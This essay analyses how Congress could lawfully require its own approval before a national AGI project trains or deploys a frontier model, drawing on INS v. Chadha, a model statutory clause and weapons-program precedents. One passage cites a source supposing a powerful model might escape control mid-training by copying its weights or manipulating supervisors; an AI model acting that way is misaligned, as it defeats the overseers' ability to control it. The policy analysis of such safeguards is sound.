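# Statutory Designs for a Binding Congressional Veto over National AGI Training and Deployment

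## What a national AGI project would be, and what kind of veto the Constitution allows

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. A national AGI project would be an effort to build AGI that the US government owns, runs or directs, even if contractors do the daily work. A congressional veto over the project would be a statute banning certain steps, chiefly training and deploying a very large model, until Congress passes a second law permitting them. No such statute exists, though parts of one are in place, and no such project is publicly known. The legal form of the veto matters because the Supreme Court has ruled out the version most people would think of first.

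Suppose an Energy Department laboratory plans to train a model for 100 days on 100,000 chips and then give it to the military and the intelligence agencies.

### Training runs and deployment

A modern AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for using them to turn an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets the weights. The developer feeds in text and other data, the model predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After weeks or months of training on thousands of specialised chips, the model can write software or draft a legal brief. In later stages, the model practises tasks and the developer rewards the results it wants. The model also picks up most of its habits about whom to obey and what to refuse during these stages. The developer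 has to test the model to find out how well it learned those habits, because they are not written as lines of code that an inspector could read.

Deployment means loading the weights onto chips and letting people or other programs send requests. The public notices when a company releases a model, but the company has often already used it in-house for some time (internal deployment). A government project might never release its model publicly. The laboratory in the example would use 240 million chip-hours to train the model and then move it onto classified networks, and ordinary citizens would see neither event.

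An AGI model could be dangerous before it is released. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a spy could steal the weights of a model in internal use, or that its own developers could misuse it. She adds that a sufficiently powerful model might escape control before training finished, by copying its weights elsewhere or manipulating its supervisors. The escape scenario is more speculative, but if it is at all plausible, a check on deployment alone would come too late. The veto would therefore cover training as well.

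Private companies already build these systems, but a government might want a national project partly for security. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that keeping model weights from a determined foreign state may be impossible without government help. Officials also dislike depending on a supplier that can refuse them, and some believe that the first country to reach AGI will gain a lasting military advantage.

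### Where things stand in December 2026

The best-known call for a national AGI project came in the 2024 report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The recommendation was not binding, and Congress has not set up such a program.

The Genesis Mission is the closest project in size to a national AGI project. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. It directs the Energy Department to connect federal supercomputers and scientific data into one platform that can support large-scale model training, and to train "scientific foundation models" on it. The order never mentions AGI. The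 energy secretary must report each year to the president, through the science adviser and the budget director, but the order provides for no report to Congress.

So far Genesis looks like a very large research program. Agencies had committed more than $5 billion and chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). By October the number of projects had reached 297 (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*). Companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were contributing $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). The Mission's head, Darío Gil, disputed reports that his office was diverting other research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The dispute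 is relevant here because Congress's control over any such project begins with the budget.

The hardware comes closer to the hypothetical project. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced two machines at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago: Solstice, with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, and Equinox, with 10,000. The stated purpose includes training "new frontier models and reasoning models for open science", according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025). ALCF's *Genesis Mission*, an undated page from the laboratory's computing facility, lists both machines as in early stages of development. In August 2026 the department started a program to develop open-weight science models (models whose weights anyone may download) with companies, laboratories and universities, according to the Chinese news portal Sina's *美国AI4S战略进入实施阶段，能源部牵头打造“创世纪”开放科学大模型*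 (2026). These are government-led training efforts, but their declared subject is science, and nobody has announced a run meant to match the leading companies' general-purpose models.

The military, meanwhile, buys AI from private companies. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), makes adapting commercial or open-source models the normal course, but agencies may develop AI internally where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. Officials were to draw up plans for high-security AI computing facilities, the Energy Department was to build national security capabilities through Genesis, and a classified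 annex was to follow within 90 days. A president can evidently get some way towards a national AGI project by memorandum, within existing appropriations.

As of early December 2026, no government-run frontier training run is publicly known in the United States. Public documents cannot rule out a secret one, because a classified annex exists or is forthcoming.

The government could also try to direct a company's training without owning anything. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute for steering private industry towards defence needs, against Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and Hegseth gave it until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein,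 2026) explains that agencies routinely use the Act to have their orders filled first for products a company already sells. The Act also lets the government compel a company to accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions the president sets, but courts have hardly tested these broader powers.

Rozenshtein's analysis depended largely on whether the Pentagon wanted an existing product or a new one. Claude without the contractual limits was arguably the same product on different terms, and he thought the broad allocation language favoured the government in that dispute. An order to retrain Claude to remove its safety restrictions would look much more like a demand for a new product, which the statute does not clearly authorise. Congress had at that point extended the Act only through September 2026. Hastings-Woodhouse raises the further possibility, which she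 calls contested, that a president might use the allocation power to claim so much of the country's computing capacity that nobody outside a government project could train a frontier model. A statute would have to define whether a training run under such orders counts as the government's own.

The Super Intelligence Force is a task force whose name is easily misunderstood. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Fortune, explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Trump announced the Force on 4 October 2026 under Clayton, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days for its work, and commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers.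 On 3 December it agreed dates with six companies for hiring outside auditors and setting internal controls, though *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that these pledges remain voluntary. Nothing in the Force's announced work involves training a model, so a statute governing training runs and deployments would cover the Energy Department's machines but not the Force.

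### What Congress may reserve to itself

Article I of the Constitution requires the House and the Senate to pass the same text and present it to the president before it can become federal law. It becomes law if he signs it, or if he vetoes it and two-thirds of each chamber vote to override him. A joint resolution follows the same process and has the same force as a bill, unless it proposes a constitutional amendment, which goes to the states instead. A joint resolution of approval permits a specific act, such as the laboratory's 100-day run.

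From 1932 onwards, Congress often used a quicker method, known as the legislative veto. A statute gave the executive a power but let one chamber, both chambers, or even a committee cancel particular uses of it by a vote, without the president's signature. The case that ended this practice concerned Jagdish Rai Chadha, a student born in Kenya who had overstayed his visa. An immigration judge suspended his deportation under a power Congress had delegated to the attorney general. The same law let either chamber overrule such a suspension, and the House did so in December 1975, without a debate or a recorded vote.

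In INS v. Chadha (1983), the Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the House could not veto an executive decision by passing a resolution on its own. The Court reasoned that the resolution was a legislative act because it changed the legal rights of a person outside Congress, so it had to pass both chambers and go to the president. Justice White, dissenting, counted nearly 200 statutes with similar veto provisions. Two weeks later the Court summarily affirmed rulings that also struck down a veto requiring both chambers, so a two-chamber veto is still unconstitutional if it does not go to the president.

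The justices struck the veto from the immigration law but left the attorney general's power in place. A court could do the same to a law that authorised the laboratory to train its model unless the House objected. The laboratory would then keep its permission to train without any check on it.

Under an approval requirement, by contrast, one statute bans the training run and a second is needed to lift the ban, both passed in the ordinary way. If the House never votes on the laboratory's request, or votes it down, the run stays illegal because of the first statute. The House has not changed anybody's legal position, so there is nothing to strike down under Chadha. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe has proposed this form for a national AGI project. "Veto" here means the power of either chamber to withhold consent.

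The strength of the veto depends largely on whether the run can go ahead if Congress does nothing. A law that let the run proceed unless Congress passed a joint resolution of disapproval would also be constitutional, but a president who wanted the run would veto the resolution. Congress would then need 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate to stop it, so 34 senators could save the project. Under an approval requirement, the project needs a majority in both chambers, so 218 representatives can block it even if every senator and the president are in favour.

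The protection has limits. The first statute needs a president willing to sign it, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto, and a later Congress can repeal it by ordinary law. Complying with Chadha also does not settle whether a president could disregard the ban by claiming power directly from the Constitution as commander in chief.

### The case for the check, and the case against

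The main argument for giving Congress this power is that a president needs people to carry out orders. A president who wanted to spy on political opponents or detain legislators would need analysts, officers, technicians and lawyers, and some of them might refuse, resign or talk to a reporter. Much of the restraint on unlawful orders comes from needing so many people, and AI that could do their jobs would reduce that number. Whoever runs the training also decides what the model will refuse, so a project that answers only to the president would let the executive make that decision for its own future workforce.

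The Anthropic dispute gives the argument some support, although it concerned a contract and not a coup. Anthropic refused to allow two uses of its model, and the government had to threaten it. If the government had trained the model itself, no company would have been in a position to refuse. The White House memorandum of June 2026 already moves in that direction. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no commercial entity can disable a system that the military depends on or block its use. The rule has a sound military purpose, which is to prevent a vendor from switching off a weapon in wartime. The memorandum also requires lawful use and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for it, but they work for the president. Training the model to refuse unlawful orders might be the better safeguard, but somebody outside the project would still have to confirm that the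 training had worked.

Opponents of the check mostly object to the delay. Trump's Genesis order describes a "race for global technology dominance", and in his June memorandum he blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed adoption. If Congress took 50 days to decide on the laboratory's request, a 100-day run would finish 150 days after the request instead of 100, and a rival abroad would not wait. The bigger worry is that one chamber could refuse approval and hold the project up indefinitely, perhaps for reasons unrelated to AI, as chambers do with other things that presidents badly want.

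The strength of this objection depends partly on what winning the race would bring. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that stopping authoritarian states from dominating through AI should be a key priority, but wants the project's leaders to keep the option of abandoning the race, because a system that nobody can control is dangerous whoever builds it. The objection's strength also depends on timing. A machine with 100,000 chips takes a long time to build, so Congress could debate a training run during construction. But once the weights exist, the laboratory could copy them to a military network within days, so a debate over deployment would keep a finished model out of use for as long as it lasted.

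## How an approval requirement would be written

An approval requirement takes two laws. The first must define the acts it bans and set out how the president may request an exception. To request one, the president sends Congress a report describing a single training run or deployment, and the second law permits only that run or deployment.

### A model clause

For the Energy Department laboratory, the first law might contain a section like the one below. A separate list of definitions would set the two thresholds. The training threshold is the amount of computation, or the measured ability, at which a training run needs approval. The deployment threshold is the use, user group or scale at which deploying a model needs approval.

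> (a) *Covered acts.* A covered act is (1) a training run above the training threshold, or (2) a use of the resulting model above the deployment threshold, including use by a federal agency or by anyone acting for an agency or under its orders. (b) *Prohibition.* Notwithstanding any other law, no agency, officer or contractor of the United States has authority to carry out a covered act, or to spend public money on one, until a joint resolution of approval permitting that act becomes law. (c) *Request.* To seek approval, the president shall send Congress a report. For a training run, it shall state the site, the hardware, the purpose, the most computation the run may use, how the weights will be protected, the tests that staff will perform during the run, and the results that would make them stop it. For a deployment, it shall state the results of those tests, the users, the permitted and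 forbidden uses, the orders the model will refuse, and the changes that staff may make without a new request. (d) *Scope and expiry.* A joint resolution of approval permits only the act it describes. Approval of a training run does not permit use of the model. Approval ends on the date in the resolution or, if there is none, after 180 days for a training run and one year for a deployment. (e) *Silence.* The prohibition stays in force until a joint resolution of approval becomes law, however long Congress takes. A committee's consent is not approval. (f) *Money.* A law that provides funds permits a covered act only if it names the act and refers to this section. (g) *Fallback.* If a court holds any other part of this section invalid, the prohibition in (b) remains.

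Subsection (a) applies to anyone under an agency's orders because the Energy Department could otherwise give the training run to a contractor, or the president could try to compel a company to do it under the Defense Production Act. It lists training and use separately, so the laboratory would need one vote before it starts training and another before it uses the finished model on a classified network. The ban in (b) covers spending as well as authority because officials who spend money that Congress has withheld already face penalties under other laws.

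The request in (c) has two versions because officials can test the model only after the training run. Before the run, they can say where the 100,000 chips are and who guards them, but they can only estimate what the model will be able to do.

The limits in (d) would matter most if the run went well. Suppose Congress has approved 240 million chip-hours, and on day 95 the model is still improving quickly. Another 30 days on the same machine would take 72 million chip-hours. The laboratory would have to stop at the approved figure and ask Congress for more, unless it had included a margin in its original request.

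Expiry also protects Congress from the president's veto. If Congress approved a deployment with no end date and later regretted it, it would have to pass a law withdrawing permission, which the president could veto. With an end date, the president has to win new majorities to extend the permission. The disadvantage is that Congress has to spend time renewing permissions it is happy with, as the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) points out for expiring powers in general.

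Subsection (e) rules out informal permission. Committee vetoes continued in practice after INS v. Chadha. By one count that the Congressional Research Service cites, Congress enacted nearly 1,000 more legislative vetoes between the 1983 decision and the end of 2013, though that figure seems to include spending provisions re-enacted every year. No court would enforce these vetoes, but agencies have reason to comply because those committees also influence their budgets. The same practice could work in the laboratory's favour if a friendly chairman wrote to say that he had no objection.

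The rule in (f) is needed because Congress often grants an agency a lump sum for a broad purpose, such as scientific computing. In Lincoln v. Vigil (1993), the Supreme Court held that an agency may generally divide such a sum among lawful uses as it sees fit. Without (f), the department's lawyers could argue that Congress had approved the run by voting money for AI computing, knowing what the laboratory planned. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 has a similar rule for military force, under which an appropriation does not authorise hostilities unless it does so specifically and states that this is its intention.

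The fallback in (g) would keep a court from striking down the check while leaving the power in place, as happened in Chadha. Congress used a similar fallback in 1986, when it transferred Washington's two airports to a new authority and created a board of nine members of Congress who could veto the authority's main decisions. If a court barred the board from acting, the authority would lose the power to make those decisions. The Supreme Court held the board unconstitutional in 1991.

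### Who can stop the run, and who can save it

These figures assume that all 435 representatives and 100 senators vote, and that the president wants the run.

| Rule | If Congress does nothing | Enough to stop the run | Enough to let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval requirement, ordinary Senate rules | The run stays illegal | 218 representatives or 41 senators | 218 representatives and 60 senators |
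| Approval requirement, guaranteed vote | The run stays illegal | 218 representatives or 51 senators | 218 representatives and 50 senators, with the vice president breaking the tie |
| Joint resolution of disapproval | The run goes ahead | 290 representatives and 67 senators | 146 representatives or 34 senators |

In the House, far fewer than 218 members may be able to block the run, because the majority party's leaders mostly decide what reaches the floor and can leave the resolution off the schedule even if it would pass.

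Because of the filibuster, ending debate on most Senate measures takes 60 votes, so 41 senators can block a resolution that the other 59 support. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog describes how this affects the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that gives Congress a fast track for cancelling agency rules but none for restoring them. Cancelling a rule takes about 50 votes, while restoring it takes 60. Under an approval requirement with no fast track, every request from the laboratory would need 60 votes. Congress can avoid this with an expedited procedure, meaning chamber rules that force a vote by a deadline and limit debate and amendment.

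The version of the check in the bottom row of the table is the weak one because it depends on Congress overriding a veto, and overrides are rare. There have been only eight since the Clinton administration, according to an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner.

The president's veto matters much less under an approval requirement. As the Congressional Research Service notes, a president is unlikely to veto permission for something the executive branch proposed. A president might veto a resolution that attached conditions, such as access to the model for an outside inspector, but would then be left without permission to train. This gives Congress some bargaining power.

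### Breyer's confirmatory law

Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, noticed soon after Chadha that a law of this type could do most of what the legislative veto had done. In *The Legislative Veto after Chadha* (Breyer 1984), he asked whether the old veto might return "in new legal clothes".

An approval requirement needs the same three parties to agree as a one-house veto does. Under a one-house veto, an executive decision survives only if neither chamber votes against it, so the executive, the House and the Senate must all accept it. Under an approval requirement, the decision has no effect until Congress passes a law confirming it. The executive proposes the decision, both chambers vote for it, and the president signs what his own officials asked for. Either chamber can still stop the decision alone, but every step that changes the law has now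 gone through both chambers and the president, which is all that Chadha requires.

If Congress does nothing, the decision stands under the old legislative veto but fails under an approval requirement. Guaranteeing a vote in each chamber removes most of this difference, and Breyer's version included a fast track. *The Regulations from the Executive In Need of Scrutiny (REINS) Act* (Adler, 2011) quotes Breyer's lecture on an advantage of the approval requirement over the old veto, which is that it "imposes on Congress a degree of visible responsibility". Under a one-house veto, a member could let a decision take effect by doing nothing and complain about it later.

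Breyer showed that Congress could do this, but his study of government regulation made him doubt that it should. According to Adler, the Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe also thought it was constitutional but a bad idea. *Spinning the Legislative Veto*, a published reply to the lecture, argued that if a determined Congress could get around Chadha with a change of form, the Court's reasoning in that case was superficial.

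Some of these doubts apply to a national AGI project more than others. The REINS Act, the bill that has come closest to Breyer's idea, would stop costly new agency rules from taking effect until Congress approved them. The House has passed versions of it, but it has never become law. At a hearing recorded in the House Judiciary Committee's *REINS Act of 2013* (2013), Representative John Conyers objected that agencies had issued 94 major rules in 2010, when the House had only 116 legislative days. A laboratory that needs months for one large run would send Congress at most a handful of requests a year, so this objection mostly doesn't apply. Representative Steve Cohen's objection at the same hearing, that members of Congress lack the expertise of agency staff, is harder to dismiss for AI than for most subjects.

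### Taking the authority away

Some lawyers think the REINS Act would be unconstitutional despite Breyer's argument. No court has ruled on it because it never passed, but the dispute affects how Congress should word subsection (b).

Ronald Levin, a law professor who testified in 2013, argued that the bill would bring back the dangers *Chadha* was meant to end, because one chamber could defeat an agency's rule by withholding its vote. James Gattuso of the Heritage Foundation answered that this "proves way too much", since by that logic any bill that passes the House and fails in the Senate has met a one-house veto. Claeys (2011) gave a more careful version of this reply in *Prepared Testimony of Eric R. Claeys*, arguing that agencies have only the rule-making power Congress gives them, so Congress may take some of it back and restore it case by case through joint resolutions.

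Gattuso and Claeys have the stronger argument about a true ban, but their reply works only if Congress actually takes the power back. The Center for Progressive Reform opposes the REINS Act, but its *Why the REINS Act Is Unconstitutional* still describes a version that would be valid. Congress could remove an agency's authority to issue major rules and have it send proposals for Congress to enact as statutes. The actual bill leaves that authority in place and only delays the rule. Even after both chambers and the president approve the rule, it remains an agency rule, which courts can strike down for the agency's mistakes. The group argues that Congress would be passing a law while denying that it had the effect of a law. The Congressional Research Service is more cautious but similarly finds that an approval procedure raises fewer constitutional concerns for a proposal than for something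 an agency already has authority to do.

This is why the model clause states that nobody "has authority" to carry out a covered act. If a weaker draft provided that "the Secretary may train the model, but shall not begin until Congress approves", an opponent could argue that the secretary already had the power and that the House was vetoing its use. Under (b), no statute gives the secretary that power until the joint resolution creates it. This reasoning applies only to powers that come from Congress, not to any that a president claims as commander in chief.

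### O'Keefe's proposal

The most developed scheme of this kind for government AI is in O'Keefe's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026). O'Keefe argues that Congress cannot foresee most of the choices about design, testing and safeguards that go into building an AI system for the government. Members can judge a particular system much more easily than they can write rules for all possible systems. He compares a congressional approval vote to the Senate's confirmation of senior officials, which also depends on judgements about character that nobody could put in a statute. If one AI system could do nearly all the work of a department, its design would matter at least as much as the choice of the department's head.

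Under his scheme, Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases", areas of government work where AI could threaten the constitutional order and a later remedy would be little help. He suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. His example is a system that combines data from many agencies with camera footage and purchased records, identifies possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. It would probably find thousands of real offences, but a president could also aim it at political opponents and ignore the crimes of allies, and a defendant would find it very hard to prove this.

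Using AI in the listed areas would then be illegal by default. O'Keefe models this on the Posse Comitatus Act, which bars regular military forces from domestic law enforcement unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Officials who wilfully broke the ban would face penalties, as would vendors who wilfully helped them.

Congress would approve in advance systems that are unlikely to displace civil servants on a dangerous scale, such as narrow AI. It would also approve testing and development in advance, which agencies could then carry out in the protected areas without a vote.

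For anything else, the president would send Congress a detailed proposal describing the system, its safeguards, its test results, its users, its permitted and forbidden uses, and the changes that staff could make later. The two branches would negotiate, and Congress would amend the proposal and pass it as an ordinary law. Congress could add an end date, require regular reports, or provide that breaking any safeguard cancels the approval. It could allow security fixes while forbidding staff to adapt the software to riskier purposes, and it could start with a small deployment and permit a larger one as confidence grew. The default ban would still apply to every other system. O'Keefe accepts that gridlock is a reasonable worry but thinks that automating the executive without closer oversight would be worse. He would also give Congress its own AI research office.

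O'Keefe's trigger depends on the kind of work the system does, whereas the model clause depends largely on size. In the running example, if the military used the laboratory's model only to plan operations abroad, the deployment would fall outside the areas O'Keefe suggests, though he does not present his list as complete. A much smaller model that sorted tips for federal investigators would fall within those areas, but the model clause might not cover it. A deployment threshold could combine the two tests.

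O'Keefe also relies on ordinary legislation, which members can amend, whereas Breyer relied on a fast track. Amendments make the bargaining possible, because members can't add a safeguard in a yes-or-no vote. But ordinary legislation is subject to the filibuster, so 41 senators could block any deployment.

### Whether Congress should vote before training

O'Keefe exempts testing and development because he wants the president to send Congress a well-specified proposal with test results, and an agency cannot test a system that it is not allowed to build. He would also give agencies a generous budget for prototypes, so that vendors would take part even though Congress might reject the finished product. He recognises that agencies might present real use as a trial, but thinks that drafting a careful definition of testing is manageable. For example, if 5,000 intelligence analysts relied on the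 laboratory's model every day for six months, a sensible definition would count that as deployment.

His reasoning is sound for the vote on deployment, which has to come after training because Congress needs the test results. But to vote on a training run beforehand, members need to know how large it is, how well the laboratory protects the weights, what staff will test along the way and what would make them stop. All of that can be written down before the run starts.

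The two votes also guard against different dangers. O'Keefe is mainly concerned with abuse of power over citizens. His exemption for prototypes adds little to that danger, because a prototype can't be used to investigate people while it is out of use. But the exemption leaves Congress no say over the risks of theft and escape that arise before deployment.

Cost is another reason to vote early. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the laboratory would have spent $720 million on computation by the time Congress first voted under O'Keefe's scheme. Members who might have refused a plan would find it harder to refuse a finished model that had cost so much.

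The best argument for his exemption, which he only touches on, is that development takes many attempts. Engineers run experiments constantly, and most lead nowhere. If each one needed an act of Congress, the project would stop. A high training threshold would avoid this problem, because the laboratory could continue its small experiments and seek Congress's approval only for the few largest runs.

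A drawback of voting early is that members would be approving a model whose abilities nobody yet knew. O'Keefe wants to spare them a similar problem, having to make rules for a system they have not seen. Smaller runs help developers forecast a model's general performance, but they are a poor guide to which specific skills it will acquire. The training vote should therefore cover only what officials can know in advance, and the deployment vote should cover the model's behaviour and users. O'Keefe gives good reasons not to require a vote on development in general, but they do not rule out requiring one on the largest runs.

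### The data centre moratorium bill

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 25 March 2026, already uses part of this structure. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres from the day it became law, and the moratorium would end only when Congress passed a later law. The bill has no expiry date and gives no official the power to waive the ban.

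The moratorium ends only when two conditions are met. First, Congress must have passed one or more laws that "ensure" a list of results, including federal review of AI products before release, a share of AI's economic gains for workers, and no increase in consumers' electricity bills from new data centres. Second, a provision in those laws must expressly end the moratorium. Without the second condition, a builder could claim that some new law on AI products and jobs had achieved the listed results and so ended the ban.

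Unlike an approval requirement for training, the bill restricts buildings and equipment, so the laboratory could train whatever it liked on a completed machine. If the machine was still under construction, work would have to stop, because the definition of a data centre has no exception for federal sites. The later law would lift the moratorium for everybody at once, whereas the model clause would leave the ban in place and permit one act at a time.

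### What a later Congress could undo

One Congress cannot bind a later one. In Dorsey v. United States (2012), which the Congressional Research Service quotes, the Supreme Court said that a later Congress "remains free to repeal the earlier statute", to change it, or to exempt a new law from it. The list of results in the data centre bill is therefore a political promise. A future Congress could end the moratorium with a one-sentence law, even if it did nothing about electricity bills.

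The model clause has the same weakness. A later Congress could override it without repealing it, by adding a line to an 800-page defence bill providing that the energy secretary "may conduct such artificial intelligence activities as the Secretary considers necessary, notwithstanding any other law". That line would be valid even though it described no particular run, set no limit on computation and had no end date. O'Keefe concedes that under his own scheme, too, Congress can hope for specific proposals and approvals but cannot bind itself to them.

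Subsection (f), the rule about money, is vulnerable too. In 1999 Congress voted emergency funds for the air campaign over Kosovo without the specific statement that the War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding, concluded in 2000 that Congress had authorised the campaign to continue by funding it. It reasoned in part that the Congress of 1973 could not dictate how the Congress of 1999 expressed its approval. A future OLC could say the same about a large appropriation for the laboratory's run, particularly if the committee papers described the run in detail. The rule would still help in the more common case, in which Congress votes a general sum for computing and nobody can show that members had the run in mind.

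The first law could encourage specific approvals by reserving its expedited procedure, with a guaranteed vote, for resolutions that name the site, the limit on computation and the end date. Laws that create such procedures sometimes prescribe the exact text of a qualifying resolution. A resolution that names all three would need only a simple majority in the Senate, while a vague one would still need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. Either chamber could change this arrangement, because the Constitution lets each one set its own rules.

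## What happened when weapons programs needed a second vote

Congress has used approval requirements before, for nuclear weapons and for nuclear trade. In 1985 the Air Force could not order more MX missiles until Congress voted again. From 2003 the Energy Department needed specific permission from Congress to develop a low-yield warhead, and in 2008 an agreement to sell nuclear fuel and reactors to India required a law approving it. Congress eventually gave its approval each time, but it learned and gained much more in some cases than in others.

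### The MX missile

The MX, which the Reagan administration called the Peacekeeper, was an intercontinental missile with ten warheads. Reagan wanted to put 100 of them in silos built for the older Minuteman missile. Critics expected the Soviet Union to destroy them there in the first wave of an attack.

The House had already held one extra vote on the MX missile, approving spending on it by 239 to 186 on 24 May 1983 (Voteview, *98th Congress > House > Vote 123*, 1983). The measure was a concurrent resolution, which needs both chambers but never goes to the president. The Supreme Court decided *Chadha* a month later, and the next time Congress wanted a second vote on the MX, it used joint resolutions.

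*Public Law 98-525*, the defence authorisation law of 19 October 1984, set aside $2.5 billion for the program, including up to 21 more missiles. It reserved $1 billion of this for spare parts, advance purchases and the deployment of 21 missiles Congress had funded a year earlier. Before the Air Force could commit the other $1.5 billion to new missiles, Reagan had to send Congress a report, no earlier than March 1985. Congress then had to pass a joint resolution approving the spending, and another under the separate law that appropriated the money. Supporters therefore had to win four votes, two in each chamber, and losing any one of them would block the spending.

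The law dictated the exact wording of the first resolution, so nobody could attach conditions to it. If a committee did not act on the resolution within 15 days, the committee lost control of it, and any member could move to bring it to the floor. Each chamber could debate the resolution for at most ten hours, could not amend it, and had to vote as soon as debate ended, so a filibuster was impossible.

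Congress also required Reagan to state that more missiles would serve national security and fit US arms control policy. He had to report findings on how the missiles would affect the vulnerability of the land-based force, and discuss where to base them and what to do about a smaller, single-warhead missile. In *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on the MX Missile*, sent on 4 March, Reagan (1985) concluded that the MX was essential to national security and that the country should deploy all 100 as soon as possible. Arms talks with the Soviet Union were about to open in Geneva, and the administration argued that a refusal would weaken its negotiators.

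The Senate passed the first resolution on 19 March by 55 to 45, with ten Democrats voting with Reagan and eight Republicans against him (Los Angeles Times, *Senate Frees MX Funds, 55 to 45*). It also passed the second. The House, which had a Democratic majority, passed the first resolution on 26 March by 219 to 213 (Voteview, 1985). If three supporters had switched sides, the vote would have been tied and the resolution would have failed. The House held the last vote two days later, 24 days after Congress received the report. The Los Angeles Times' *House Gives Final Approval for 21 More MXs, 217 to 210* (1985) counted 156 Republicans in favour, so 61 Democrats joined them.

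Reagan treated the restriction as binding. According to a summary of his report from the Executive Office of the President, he asked Congress to remove its restrictions on the 1985 funds, which it had withheld since the previous autumn.

Congress got little from the resolutions apart from the report, because nobody could amend them. It gained more over the following months. As soon as the House had voted, four Democratic senators who had backed the 21 missiles (Robert Byrd, Sam Nunn, Albert Gore and David Boren) announced that they would try to stop the program at 40 missiles in silos. The Christian Science Monitor's *House seals OK of MXs; four senators say `no more'* reports that they wanted to buy only 12 missiles in 1986, as spares, when Reagan was asking for 48. On 23 May the Senate voted 78 to 20 to limit deployment to 50, and the Air Force never deployed more. The Los Angeles Times'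 *Did Senate Vote Deal Fatal Blow to Future of MX?* (1985) attributes the vote partly to worry about the budget deficit and partly to opposition that had grown with every vote. By September Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had written to the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon had "no problem" with 50, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985).

It is hard to know how much the forced votes contributed to this. Congress imposed the limit through the annual defence bill, which it could have done without them. The March resolution would still have passed, by 51 to 49, if all four senators had opposed it. But the votes kept the missile on Congress's agenda for most of a month and made every member take a public position on it.

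The same 1984 law set a weaker condition for testing an anti-satellite weapon launched from an F-15 fighter. Reagan had to certify, among other things, that the United States was trying in good faith to negotiate limits on such weapons with the Soviet Union. The ban on tests lifted 15 days after Congress received the certification, although the Air Force could conduct no more than two successful tests that year. A president can meet a condition like that alone, whereas for the MX Reagan had to persuade 61 members of the other party.

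### Low-yield warheads

In November 1993 Congress adopted the Spratt-Furse amendment, which barred the Energy Department from research and development that could lead to the production of a new nuclear weapon with a yield below five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. Its supporters feared that presidents would be more willing to use small weapons. The amendment included no procedure for requesting permission, so a president who wanted such a weapon had to get Congress to change the law.

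The Bush administration asked for that change in March 2003. Kucia's *Administration Seeks Repeal of Ban on Nuclear Weapon Research* reports the Pentagon's argument that the ban had damaged efforts to counter weapons of mass destruction. Officials said that small warheads could destroy buried bunkers and stocks of chemical weapons. A history by the Congressional Research Service (2018) quotes their complaint that the ban also had a "chilling effect" on the training of weapons scientists, because it covered any activity that might lead to production. This was a fair point, since a physicist studying a new design often can't know whether anyone will build it.

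The Republican-controlled Senate voted 51 to 43 to reject an attempt to keep the ban. Jack Reed, a Democrat, proposed allowing research but still prohibiting engineering development, the phase in which designers turn a concept into something a factory can build. John Warner, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, offered a milder version that allowed research but barred the energy secretary from beginning engineering development, or any later phase, "unless specifically authorized by Congress". The Arms Control Association's *Congress Approves Research on New Nuclear Weapons* reports that Warner's amendment passed by 59 to 38. Senators adopted a similar rule for a nuclear weapon designed to penetrate the ground before exploding.

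The administration already had to request money for each phase of a new weapon. The reason given in the Senate debate for adding a separate authorisation was that it made Congress's right to decide "absolutely clear" and left designers free to study and propose what they liked (Congressional Record, 2003). The House passed the final defence bill by 362 to 40, according to Dawn's *US lifts ban on low-yield N-bombs* (2003), and Bush signed it on 24 November. The Arms Control Association's *Congress Authorizes New Weapons Research* notes that the bill also authorised up to $6 million for advanced concepts, which might include such warheads.

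Congress had therefore moved its control from research to engineering development. This supports both O'Keefe's exemption for experiments and a high training threshold.

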